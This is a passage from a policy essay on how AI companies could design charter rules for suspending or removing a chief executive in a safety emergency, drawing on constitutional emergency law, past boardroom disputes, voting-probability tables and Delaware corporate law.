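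These protections could also stop a justified removal. A president who suspects an attempt can dismiss cabinet members before they sign the declaration. The vice president may hold back for fear of looking like a usurper. After a crowd attacked the Capitol in January 2021, the House asked Vice President Mike Pence to use section 4 of the 25th Amendment against Donald Trump. Pence refused, writing that the amendment was not a means of punishment.

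Executives who report to a company's chief executive should therefore be able to bring evidence, but a removal should not depend on their consent. Section 4 also sets the right default for disputed cases. If Congress cannot decide, the elected president returns to power, so those seeking removal have to keep persuading others.

### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Germany's 1919 constitution let the president both invoke emergency powers and decide how to use them. Under Article 48, if public safety was seriously disturbed or endangered, he could take the measures he thought necessary, use the army and suspend seven basic rights. He had to inform the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, and withdraw the measures if it demanded it. A minister also had to sign each order, but the president appointed the ministers and could dissolve the Reichstag.

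In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the government's budget plans. President Paul von Hindenburg imposed them by decree, and the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version of the decree while no parliament was sitting to object.

In 1932 President Paul von Hindenburg used Article 48 of the German constitution to remove the leaders of Prussia, by far the largest German state. His chancellor, Franz von Papen, argued that Prussia's leaders could not keep order after a deadly street battle involving Nazi stormtroopers. Papen had lifted a national ban on the stormtroopers the month before. Hindenburg's decree put Papen in charge of Prussia's government. Prussia sued, and one of the national government's lawyers was Carl Schmitt, whose theory of emergencies fits the episode fairly well. The court restored some of the ministers' formal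 rights but left Papen in control. In February 1933, after a fire at the Reichstag, Hindenburg used Article 48 again at Adolf Hitler's request to suspend civil liberties, which did not return until the Nazis fell.

Papen helped create the disorder, proposed the remedy and took the job. The equivalent at an AI company might be a research chief who cuts the testing staff, reports that testing has broken down under the chief executive and offers to take over.

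### Rules for a company

A charter could bar anyone who proposes or votes for a removal from becoming chief executive or interim chief executive for perhaps three years. It should also stop them from profiting from the removal in other ways. OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic within two days of dismissing Altman, which made it easier to question their motives. The override body should have no power to sell or merge the company until the case is over.

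It is less clear whether the ban should cover witnesses. Mira Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman and then became interim chief executive. If giving evidence disqualified people from promotion, an ambitious deputy who found a falsified test result might keep quiet. A fair compromise would bar witnesses from taking over on the day of the removal but let them compete for the permanent job later.

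Directors who should not vote include the accused, the accuser, close relatives of the accused, employees who report to the accused, and anyone with a large stake in a company that would gain from the removal. On OpenAI's board in 2023, Sutskever had written memos accusing Altman and Greg Brockman. This rule would have excluded Sutskever, Altman and probably Brockman, leaving the three independent directors to decide.

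Either side can abuse a conflict-of-interest rule. Altman suggested that Adam D'Angelo leave the board because of a conflict, and Helen Toner suspected that this was an excuse. The charter should therefore list what counts as a conflict, and directors should declare theirs every year. The board and the trust or nonprofit parent could agree in advance on a retired judge who could settle a new dispute within a day.

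The body that starts a removal should also differ from the one that confirms it. Anthropic could let its Long-Term Benefit Trust suspend the chief executive and leave the final decision to the directors with no conflict of interest. But the trust can replace a majority of the directors, so it could remove those who disagreed. For the board to be a real check, the trust would have to give up that right between the suspension and the board's vote. OpenAI has a similar problem because nearly the same people sit on both of its boards. Its Safety and Security Committee could start a removal, but the committee's members should not vote on it.

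### How many votes

Suppose seven directors vote on whether to remove a chief executive. Each votes to remove with probability 0.8 in a real emergency and 0.2 in a false one, and they decide independently. The chance that exactly four vote to remove in a real emergency is

35 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2³ = 11.5%

because there are 35 ways to choose four directors out of seven. Adding the chances of five, six and seven votes gives 97%, the share of real emergencies in which at least four vote to remove.

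The table also gives results for directors who share the same evidence. These results assume that the evidence misleads all the directors in one case in ten, so that they vote as they would in the opposite situation.

| Votes needed | Real emergencies caught, independent votes | Wrongful removals in false emergencies, independent votes | Real emergencies caught, shared evidence | Wrongful removals in false emergencies, shared evidence |
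|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 97% | 3.3% | 87% | 12.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 85% | 0.5% | 77% | 8.9% |
| 6 of 7 | 58% | 0.04% | 52% | 5.8% |

Raising the number of votes required from four to six makes wrongful removals about 90 times rarer if the votes are independent, but only about halves them if the voters rely on the same evidence, because a convincing forgery can fool six people almost as easily as four. OpenAI's directors all relied on one memo, so requiring more votes would not have protected them much if the memo's claims were false.

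Pressure has a similar effect. If two of the seven directors always copy the chair, the chair in effect has three votes. When removal requires four votes, wrongful removals rise from 3.3% to 12%, and the board catches only 88% of real emergencies. Directors could reduce this effect by writing down their views before anyone speaks, but they would still have read the same documents.

The best requirement also depends on who can start a case. Suppose 1,000 proposals reach the board and only 100 are about real emergencies. If four votes are enough, the board misses about 3 real emergencies and wrongly removes 30 leaders. If it takes five, the board misses 15 and wrongly removes 4, which is fewer mistakes in total. But if half of the proposals are about real emergencies, four votes give about 33 mistakes and five give 76. A careful body that screens out weak accusations therefore allows a lower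 voting requirement. (This counts both mistakes equally, though missing a real danger may be far worse.)

Excluding conflicted directors also changes how often the board decides correctly. If two of the seven cannot vote and removal still takes four votes, four of the remaining five must agree. They would remove the leader in only 74% of real emergencies, the same rate as if the two had stayed and always voted no. If removal takes a majority of those entitled to vote, three votes are enough. The board would then remove the leader in 94% of real emergencies, but also in 5.8% of false ones. Failing to specify in the charter which rule applies makes a lawsuit during an emergency more likely.

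A board and a second body together can catch more real emergencies and wrongly remove fewer leaders than a seven-member board that requires five votes. Suppose five trustees, who are as reliable as the directors, must propose a removal by majority before four of the seven directors confirm it. Together they catch 91% of real emergencies and wrongly remove a leader in about 0.2% of false alarms. Some of this gain comes from having twelve people decide instead of seven. The gain shrinks if the directors only read the trustees' summary, so they should hear the witnesses and the chief executive's answer themselves.

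### Guardians who do too much

These rules leave open who checks the override body. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student there, criticise companies that raise money from investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up for the mission. They call the guardians "agents without principals" because nobody outside the group can replace them and no pay scheme can reward progress towards a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity.

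The usual worry is that such guardians will do too little and give in to investors. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, harming investors and setting back their own mission. They call this "double trouble", and their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual division of power. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. An eleven-member board protected the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Nine of the board's members chose one another and their successors, and only those nine could remove one of the group. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the board, it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

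The dispute that became public was about Israel. Avi Zinger had a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream there, and he also sold it in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders, including the West Bank. In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence promising that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that it had not agreed to this.

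Over 30 US states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund had held $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to run the business under the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand in Israel and the territories, where the board had tried to end sales.

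The board sued Unilever the next month. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with its consent. An arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably refused to fund two groups she had chosen that supported boycotting Israel, and the board sued again that November. By then Unilever had decided to separate its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which it did in 2025. Ben & Jerry's also accused Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its political activism (Fortune, 2026).

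Magnum then limited the independent directors to nine years, counting time already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the owner had appointed. Magnum also alleged serious misconduct by Mittal, according to CFO Brew (2026). Ben Cohen, a co-founder of the company, said that Magnum claimed to be "future-proofing" the board while "actually dismantling it". In January 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

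The case shows that guardians can badly misjudge their power, but the financial harm is harder to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results that week. They mention that its chief executive later announced his retirement, but the Reuters headline they cite linked this to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The paper discloses that Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses.

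Divided authority probably caused some of the trouble too. The board could announce a policy, but Unilever controlled the people who would carry it out. An override body that could suspend a chief executive but not cut off his access to the company's systems would be in much the same position.

OpenAI is Fried and Reiter's other example of double trouble. The directors put investors' money at risk, Altman returned, and researchers who cared about safety later left, including Sutskever and Murati. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had reasons other than safety, but argue that the result was the same. The investors were lucky because OpenAI's value later rose greatly. Two companies are too few to show how often guardians fail, especially since one of them had worked tolerably for twenty years.

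An override power is also narrower than the powers in either case. "Hiding a dangerous test result" is much easier to judge than "benefiting humanity" or a "social mission". Fried and Reiter's criticism is a good reason to keep the grounds for an override specific, so that others can tell when the override body has exceeded them.

### Guardians who do too little

Other scholars expect guardians to give in. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe an "amoral drift" in which market pressure makes public companies abandon their social goals. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a clean company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting. A small shareholder may dislike pollution but still sell, knowing that one decision will hardly affect the outcome. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins, so directors who want to keep control may start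 polluting before anyone makes a bid.

After Altman's return, the law professor Roberto Tallarita applied this idea to AI companies, writing that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves from the wrong people. They weakened ordinary shareholders but left power with "superstakeholders", such as staff who own shares and technology companies that supply money and computers. These groups brought Altman back in 2023, and giving the guardians more votes would not have stopped them.

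Both criticisms can be true of the same board. OpenAI's directors acted boldly on a Friday and gave way the following Tuesday. Guardians are most likely to do too much when they decide alone and in secret, and the risk that they will do too little grows once everyone with money at stake has heard about the decision. Requiring a second body to confirm a removal can reduce the first risk. To reduce the second, guardians need secure seats, pay that does not depend on the share price, and a duty to explain in writing why they did not act.

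### What a failsafe costs

Investors can also use a failsafe to end the guardians' powers. Fried and Reiter think the failsafe makes Anthropic safer for investors than OpenAI. They do not expect investors to use it when humanity is really in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government action. Fried and Reiter accept that the failsafe also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

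That drawback may be larger than they suggest. Investors may not know that humanity is in danger, because the override body may have to keep the evidence confidential. It could not, for example, send thousands of shareholders detailed results on how a model helps make a pathogen. Well-meaning investors could therefore see a successful chief executive dismissed without explanation and reverse the decision. Trustees who foresee this may not act unless their case is overwhelming and easy to publish.

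OpenAI's charter contains a weaker check. Holders of two thirds of the voting power outside the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors of the business in any twelve months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. Fried and Reiter think this has "little bite". A similar rule might suit an override body, though, because shareholders who lost confidence in the trustees could replace some of them each year but could not reinstate a dismissed chief executive within days.

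Before Anthropic went public, its investors may have had another check. Its charter allowed a separate agreement under which certain matters needed the approval of either one particular director, apparently the one elected by preferred shareholders, or at least 61% of the directors. The trust chose four of the seven directors, or 57%, so they could not reach that threshold alone. The agreement was private, so outsiders could not tell whether it covered dismissing the chief executive. A charter that creates an override power should state that no private agreement can limit it.

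### Outside deciders

Like a bank regulator, an AI regulator would have nothing to gain personally from removing a chief executive. The most prominent recent proposal for more government power over AI companies comes from Amodei, one of the people it would restrain. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry.

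The government could stop a company from training a dangerous model, using it internally or releasing it. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since one company that defects could endanger the public.

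None of the five elements would let the government remove a company's leaders. There is a good case for this omission, even if it also protects the chief executive who proposed them. A government that could dismiss the head of an AI company might do so because the company had refused military work or criticised the president. An order to halt a model is harder to abuse in this way, and a charter could still make knowingly defying such an order a ground for suspension.

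These powers may not become law soon. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation that the incoming Democratic Congress passed.

State attorneys general already have some authority over OpenAI. Fried and Reiter interpret its agreements with California and Delaware as allowing those states' attorneys general to intervene if the Foundation keeps directors who act against the mission. But Fried and Reiter also cite Tallarita's observation that attorneys general are usually too busy and understaffed to police charities well. An attorney general probably could not decide on a removal within two days but could review it months later.

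Independent evaluators could notice a falsified result before any trustee did, and they would understand what it meant. Amodei proposes giving them "roughly employee-like access", and he says Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, by News From The States (2026), reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls.

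A company can stop inviting evaluators who embarrass it. Testing a model also takes different skills from judging whether an executive lied, which depends on documents, motives and witnesses. Evaluators should therefore have the right to start a case but not to decide it, and the company should not be able to end their access while the case is open.

A company that wants outsiders to make the decision could appoint a standing panel of, for example, a retired judge, a former safety regulator and an AI researcher with no stake in the company or its competitors. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give some of the board's powers to other people. The panel's members would need a retainer, security clearance where necessary and protection from lawsuits, since they would probably take on the directors' legal duties along with their powers. They would also need to practice together before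 an emergency. If they first met during one, they would have to rely on whoever briefed them, usually the company's management.

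## Time limits, interim leaders and review

A vote to suspend a chief executive leaves the company with an unproved accusation and a temporary leader whom few people chose. The longer the suspension lasts, the more it amounts to a removal that nobody had to justify. Governments have a similar problem with states of emergency, which they often declare in a panic and then keep because they are convenient.

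### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed making emergencies harder to continue the longer they last. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He expected democracies to survive terrorism, but feared that frightened politicians would restrict freedom for a while and never restore it. Under his "supermajoritarian escalator", the support needed to keep an emergency going rises in steps:

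| Period | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| The first week, or up to two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | The government alone |
| The next two or three months | A simple majority of the legislature |
| The next two months | 60% |
| The next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

Each vote forces a public debate about whether the emergency is still necessary. As the required majority rises, smaller and smaller minorities can end the emergency, so a government that wants to keep its powers has a reason to use them mildly. Legislators who voted yes in the frightening first week can also change their minds later without looking weak. The required majority falls gradually, at the same pace as it rose, so a government cannot let one emergency lapse and declare another the next day by a bare majority.

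Ackerman compared this with what some countries already did. In Israel a simple majority can renew an emergency every year, and the country had been under one since its founding. Poland allows 90 days and one extension of 60, after which the emergency must end whatever the danger. Ackerman thought such a rigid limit would tempt a government in real trouble to break the law. South Africa came closest to his idea, since every extension after the first needs 60% of the National Assembly. But the governing party had won 266 of the 400 seats, so it could renew an emergency without votes from other parties.

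### Counting votes on a board of seven

If a trust like Anthropic's could suspend the chief executive for 14 days by a simple majority, and the board could then extend the suspension three times by 30 days each, the suspension could last up to 104 days. Market Basket's directors received their investigators' report 97 days after suspending Arthur Demoulas, so the schedule probably couldn't be much shorter. The periods Ackerman proposed would leave an AI company under temporary leadership for most of a year.

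Percentages work badly on small boards because different thresholds can require the same number of votes. On a board of seven directors, a majority is four votes, 60% and 70% both require five, and 80% requires six. With five trustees, the same four thresholds would require three, three, four and four votes. A charter should therefore state the number of votes.

The table uses the earlier example, in which each of seven directors independently judges a real emergency correctly 80% of the time. The last column assumes that an investigation raises this rate to 90% by the second extension and 95% by the third.

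| Extension | Votes needed | Chance of passing in a real emergency, no new evidence | Chance of passing, improving evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 7 | 97% | 97% |
| Second | 5 of 7 | 85% | 97% |
| Third | 6 of 7 | 58% | 96% |

If the directors learn nothing new and vote the same way each time, the suspended leader returns in 42% of real emergencies. If the evidence keeps improving, the suspension is about as likely to pass each vote as it was the one before. The escalator therefore puts pressure on directors who suspend a leader and then fail to investigate. It would not help against a convincing forgery, which would mislead the directors at every vote.

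In a company, unlike in a state, the escalator has a loophole. A Delaware board can normally dismiss its chief executive by a simple majority, so four directors who lost the vote on the second extension could dismiss him the same afternoon. Delaware lets a charter require more votes for particular decisions, so the charter could require five or six votes to dismiss him over the same accusations until the investigators report. Lawyers who want to protect the board's ordinary power would dislike this. The alternative is to leave the loophole open and require directors who use it to say that they are relying on their ordinary power.

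The charter also has to choose between requiring a number of votes and requiring a percentage of the directors able to vote, because the two can give opposite results in the same dispute. At Anthropic, if removal required five votes, the trust's four directors would need help from someone in a seat that the founders' vote controls. But if removal required a percentage, and Dario and Daniela Amodei had to sit out because of their conflict of interest, the trust's four would be 80% of the remaining five and could meet any percentage in Ackerman's scheme by themselves.

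### If the votes run out

When an emergency lapses under Ackerman's scheme, ordinary government resumes. The equivalent for a company is to reinstate the chief executive, just as a president regains power under the Twenty-fifth Amendment unless Congress decides that the president is unable to serve.

For most accusations this is the right default. If a suspension continued when nobody acted, someone with a pretext could keep a leader out by starting one and then delaying.

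It suits a safety emergency less well. A leader who did hide a dangerous test result would return to an office where the witnesses still work and the model is still available. Under the invented figures used earlier for the standard of proof, suspension was worthwhile above a 20% probability of guilt, and permanent removal above 60%. If the probability is still 40% after three months, permanent removal isn't justified, but restoring all the leader's powers would ignore a substantial risk.

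A charter can deal with this by treating the leader's return and the model's release as separate decisions. The chief executive would return, but the company could not release or expand the use of the disputed model until outside evaluators had cleared it. For a year, the returning leader could not dismiss or demote a witness without the override body's consent. These restrictions would burden an innocent chief executive much less than losing the job.

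Allies of the chief executive might also withhold documents to use up the time. An outside referee, such as a retired judge, could add back the days lost to obstruction, up to a fixed limit. The override body should not have this power, since it could then extend any suspension by complaining of delay.

### Breaking the rules openly

In 2003, Oren Gross, also a law professor, argued instead that officials facing a catastrophe may sometimes have to act illegally, provided they openly admit what they have done. The public, or its representatives, then decides whether to ratify the action or hold the officials responsible. Gross thought this could protect the law better than stretching it, because a stretched rule becomes a precedent. Officials would also hesitate to act, since they could not know whether anyone would forgive them.

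Ackerman replied that public lawlessness might spread. Officials who have treated breaking the law as a virtue during a panic have a reason to prolong the panic, and a frightened public may ratify almost anything.

The proposal works badly for removing a company's chief executive. A president who breaks the law may still command the police and the army, but trustees who suspended a chief executive without the right to do so would depend on the staff and the bank to obey them, and a court could declare the suspension invalid.

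It is more useful for smaller emergencies. Suppose a security engineer sees the chief executive's account copying a model to an unknown server at 3 a.m., and blocks the account without authority. The engineer should report this at once, and the override body should meet that day to approve or reverse it. A charter could protect employees who acted honestly and reported promptly, even if the copying turned out to be an authorised backup. Under such a charter, the engineer would no longer be breaking the rules.

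Many lawyers dislike any suggestion that ordinary law must give way in an emergency. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, criticised fashionable talk of leaving the US Constitution behind in times of danger. David Dyzenhaus, who warned about judges giving empty approval to emergency measures, thinks governments can usually design institutions that keep emergency decisions under law. One of his examples is a British tribunal for immigration cases involving national security. When the government relied on secret evidence, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate could see and challenge it on behalf of the person concerned.

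An AI company could also use a special advocate. Some evidence against a chief executive might come from employees who feared retaliation, or describe dangerous capabilities that few people should read about. A special advocate could question those employees and examine that evidence without passing on the details to the executive. It is hard to defend people who cannot hear the whole accusation, but this arrangement would let the override body test its evidence within days, without publishing it first.

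Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that legal design achieves much in an emergency. They argue that judges and legislators defer to the executive because it has more information and can act faster, and that politics and public opinion restrain it more than law does. Other researchers have tested how much difference written limits make.

### What written limits change

Some evidence favours written limits. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that a constitution's content affects when governments declare emergencies, and their results suggest that constitutions constrain even military governments that took power in coups. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Terrorism and emergency constitutions in the Muslim world*, earlier research shows that written emergency provisions effectively constrain democratic governments after terrorist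 attacks.

Older studies disagree about how constitutional emergency provisions relate to repression. The political scientist Christian Davenport found in 1996 that governments whose constitutions mentioned emergencies or martial law were less willing to use repression. In 2004 Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe found more human rights abuses where emergency provisions limited the executive more tightly.

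The earlier study of unlawful emergencies also complicates the case for strict rules. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break their constitutions, but they also found more unlawful emergencies where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve the declaration. The second finding is a problem for proposals to have a second body confirm a removal.

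One possible explanation is that every added requirement gives a government another rule to break. A declaration approved by one chamber may be lawful in a country with only one, but unlawful where a second must also approve it. The requirement might still prevent some abuses, but a count of unlawful declarations would not include emergencies that governments decided not to declare. Another possible explanation is that governments act without approval when getting it is slow. A company can reduce that risk by letting one body act alone for a few days.

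One part of the pattern reversed during the pandemic. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that stronger rule of law contributed to a higher risk. Perhaps active courts and journalists catch more violations. Democracies may also have had more procedures that they could not follow during a lockdown. More permissive emergency provisions were also associated with a higher risk, so relaxing the rules would not clearly reduce violations.

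Researchers cannot assign constitutions to countries at random, so these studies cannot separate the effect of a rule from the reasons a country adopted it. Still, they give good reason to think that written limits sometimes matter. Such limits probably matter more in a company than in a state, because a company that ignores its charter can quickly be taken to a court it cannot control.

### Choosing the interim leader in advance

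The directors of Allegro, the energy software company, removed Eldon Klaassen and replaced him at the same meeting with Ray Hood, one of the four who had voted him out. This filled the job immediately, but such an appointment makes people suspect that the stated reasons for the removal were a pretext. A rule barring those who vote for a removal from taking the job would have prevented this, but the company would have needed someone else ready.

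A chief executive may choose a loyal friend as interim leader, but the override body may choose its own ally. Ackerman faces a similar problem with the committees that oversee an emergency. He wants the opposition to chair them, but he would have it offer three names and let the majority choose the least objectionable. Similarly, a chief executive could nominate three people each year, and the override body could choose one as interim leader and one as a reserve. Both should agree in writing to serve, and staff should know who they are.

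The list might still include no one suitable, since a chief executive could nominate three loyalists. The override body should be able to reject the whole list once and ask for another. If the second list is no better, the body should be able to choose any senior employee who has taken no part in the case.

### What the interim leader may not do

When a company's leadership is in dispute, Delaware courts customarily issue a status quo order while the case is pending. The order stops the people in control from doing anything outside the ordinary course of business. In 2013 the Delaware Court of Chancery issued one for Westech Capital that named three temporary directors and kept the sitting chief executive in place.

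A charter could impose similar limits from the first day, without waiting for a judge. The interim leader should not be able to:

- sell, merge or dissolve the company
- change the charter or bylaws, or issue shares that alter who controls the company
- release a more capable model, or start a larger training run than the company had already approved
- send model weights outside the company's own secure systems
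- dismiss witnesses or close the investigation

An interim leader should need no special permission to pay staff, serve customers, fix security faults, or restrict or withdraw a model. The phrase "ordinary course of business" is too vague to define these powers on its own. An AI company may release models every few weeks, so an interim leader could reasonably call a dangerous release ordinary.

These limits can do harm, because a rival might want the chief executive suspended in order to delay a launch, and sometimes the new model is safer than the one it replaces. The override body and an independent evaluator should be able to approve a release together. If they refuse, the pause would end when the suspension does, unless the model itself is in dispute.

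### Weights, accounts and agents

Before they dismissed Klaassen, Allegro's directors asked key officers to secure the bank accounts, intellectual property and other important assets, according to the law firm Morris James. An AI company's most valuable asset, its model weights, is easier to take than most assets. Anyone who can copy the weights can give a competitor or a foreign government much of what the company spent years building.

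A court may recognise this risk, but perhaps too late. In a 2014 dispute over a company that mainly held intellectual property, the judge, John Noble, limited activities outside the ordinary course of business and specifically mentioned the sale of that property. A judge could do the same for model weights, but not in the first hour after a suspension.

The safest arrangement is for nobody to have sole control of the weights at any time. Copying or deleting them should require two people from different departments, and neither the chief executive nor the interim leader should be able to appoint both. To secure the weights on the day of a suspension, the company would then only need to cancel the chief executive's access.

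The company would also need to stop any AI agents working under the chief executive's authority. An agent that the chief executive started on Thursday could still be moving files or sending instructions on Saturday, after the company had blocked the executive's own account. The company should therefore cancel every credential that the chief executive had issued or delegated. It should practise this once a year, since software built around one person's permissions may fail when those permissions are removed.

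Blocking a suspended leader's accounts does not stop the leader from influencing staff. After Market Basket suspended Demoulas and his allies, two of his lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to press employees to support him, though the company had told them to stay away. The company eventually obtained an injunction against them.

Procopio, a law firm that advises on such disputes, warns that a dismissed founder often still runs the company while the court case proceeds. It concludes that control "has to be executable". The directors do not yet control the company if, for example, only the chief executive's assistant can open the payroll system.

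### Keeping the records

Both sides in the Market Basket dispute had trouble with missing or hidden messages. In the *Market Basket Answer and Counterclaim* (2025), Demoulas's lawyers alleged that employees aligned with his sisters had reportedly deleted relevant texts in the days after his suspension. Demoulas and his two lieutenants got temporary phones, and he at first hid his from the court. A businessman who had called for a customer boycott deleted his messages with Demoulas's spokeswoman.

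A charter should ban the deletion of records as soon as an inquiry opens, before the chief executive hears about it. The ban should cover test results, logs showing which people and AI agents handled the model, and all messages about the case. It should apply equally to members of the override body, including on their personal phones. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman in a disappearing email. An outside law firm could have kept a permanent copy without telling anyone.

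If someone destroys records after the freeze begins, investigators should be able to presume that the records would have hurt that person's case. Without this rule, a person who falsified a test result could be better off deleting it than explaining it.

### Answering the accusation

On the first day, the override body should publish a short statement with the ground for suspension, the name of whoever is in charge and the date of the next vote. It need not reveal the evidence. Staff would learn much more from "knowingly withheld a required test result" than from "not consistently candid", the phrase OpenAI's board used in 2023, and the accusers would have to prove that specific claim later. A fuller account should follow before the first extension, and an outside reviewer should approve anything left out for security.

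The chief executive should receive the accusation in writing when the suspension begins and be able to answer it within a few days. A warning beforehand would be fairer, but in a case of concealment it would give a guilty person time to hide more. A short suspension followed quickly by a hearing seems a reasonable compromise. The longer the suspension, the more of the evidence the chief executive should see.

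At Market Basket, the investigators interviewed Demoulas and 23 other current and former employees, and he never disputed their conclusions, according to Laster. The board invited him to the meeting at which it dismissed him, but he did not attend. This process was much fairer than OpenAI's. Its obvious weakness was that Quinn Emanuel, the firm that investigated him, had already advised the directors and commented on their draft suspension letters, and later represented them at the trial.

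Delaware law required no more independence than that, and the investigators may have been right, but a staff member who already distrusted the board would have had good reason to doubt them. A company could choose an investigator years in advance, at a fixed fee, from a firm that does no other work for the company, its leaders or the override body. The investigator should report to people who did not vote for the suspension.

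For governments, Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on oversight committees with immediate access to every document, and would require a public report within a year of the emergency's end. The equivalent in a company would be a final review controlled by neither the accusers nor the chief executive, whether restored or new.

Suspension can also create the grounds for dismissal. Demoulas argued that he had to fight back to protect his reputation, and that the directors then used his campaign against him. Laster called this a "Terminator argument", after the film about a killer who travels back in time, because it attacked the suspension in order to undo the dismissal. He rejected it because he had found the suspension sound.

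A charter should not let an override body provoke an innocent leader and then remove them for reacting angrily. Public criticism of the board should not count as misconduct, but threatening witnesses or leaking dangerous technical information should. The override body should list any such conduct as a new accusation and give the leader time to answer it.

### Who holds the office: section 225

If the two sides still disagree about who runs the company, section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets the Court of Chancery decide. Any shareholder or director may bring the case, and so may an officer whose own position is in dispute. A suspended chief executive could therefore sue, as could a trust that holds shares or someone who owns a single share in Anthropic. An outside panel with no shares could not, so a charter that gives such a panel power should require a director or the trust to defend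 the panel's decisions in court.

The court considers only what it needs to decide who holds the office. The law firm Fox Rothschild explains that this usually excludes side issues such as whether directors breached their duties. The court can consider such issues if they affect the answer, as it did for Demoulas. Morris James' *Chancery Resolves Section 225 Dispute and Declines to Invalidate Written Consents* adds that the court may also consider whether fraud, deceit or a breach of contract tainted the removal. ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required* explains that deceit can include a false statement that gets a chief executive to attend the meeting.

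Directors can sue first instead of waiting for the chief executive to do so. Market Basket's board had its own case ready and filed it at 10:37 on the night it dismissed Demoulas, about half an hour after mediation failed. The filing brought the dispute before a judge immediately, so its timing is at least as consistent with good planning as with the pretext his lawyers alleged.

Section 225 cases can reach trial in 90 days or less, according to *Be Careful What You Ask For in a Section 225 Case* (McNally, 2017). Market Basket's case took 223 days from filing to judgment. Yet Andrew Liazos, one of Demoulas's lawyers, complained that it was "truncated" (*Attorneys reflect on Delaware court's backing of Market Basket CEO firing*, 2026).

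No court could hold a full trial in the five days that OpenAI's dispute lasted, so a company needs a quicker decision that a court can later correct. A retired judge could rule within 48 hours on whether the override body had followed the procedure and had some evidence for a listed ground. Staff and banks could then rely on that ruling instead of competing press releases, although it would not settle whether the chief executive was guilty.

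Old contracts can disrupt plans for interim leaders. In August 2026 a Delaware judge stayed a lawsuit over the authority of Iridium Industries' interim finance chief because of a shareholder agreement nearly thirty years old. Law360's *Del. Chancery Sends Iridium CFO Dispute To Arbitration* reports that arbitrators first had to decide whether they should hear the dispute. An AI company should check its shareholder agreements and employment contracts for arbitration clauses before it adopts an override power.

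### Attorneys general and charities

If a charity's board misuses an override power, a state attorney general can generally investigate and ask a court to stop the directors from abusing their position. This matters for OpenAI's Foundation, but probably little for Anthropic, which is not controlled by a charity.

The law does not guarantee that an attorney general will hear about a dispute in time. Section 226 lets the Court of Chancery appoint a custodian to keep a company running when its directors are deadlocked, and anyone who requests one for a charity must send the application to Delaware's attorney general within a week. Section 225, which covers disputes over who leads an organization, has no such requirement for charities. A nonprofit parent could fill this gap by promising to report any use of an override power to the attorney general within a week, with the evidence attached.

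An attorney general is better suited to reviewing a leader's removal than to making the initial decision. The office can demand documents that staff and journalists cannot get, and its lawyers do not own shares in the company. But Delaware and California both elect their attorneys general, and one who was running for higher office might welcome a fight with a famous technology company. Asking a court to confirm any order that changes the company's leadership would reduce that risk.

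### Penalties for bad faith

Someone who invents a safety emergency to take over a company should face a penalty beyond losing the vote. Delaware's existing penalties are slow. Under Section 225, removing a director takes two cases, one after the other. The first must end in a felony conviction connected with the director's duties or a judgment that the director was disloyal. In the second, the Court of Chancery must find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm.

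Disobeying the court is riskier for individuals than for the company. Officers and directors who ignore an order can be held in contempt, but section 227 limits the company's penalty to $5,000, a trivial amount for a large AI company.

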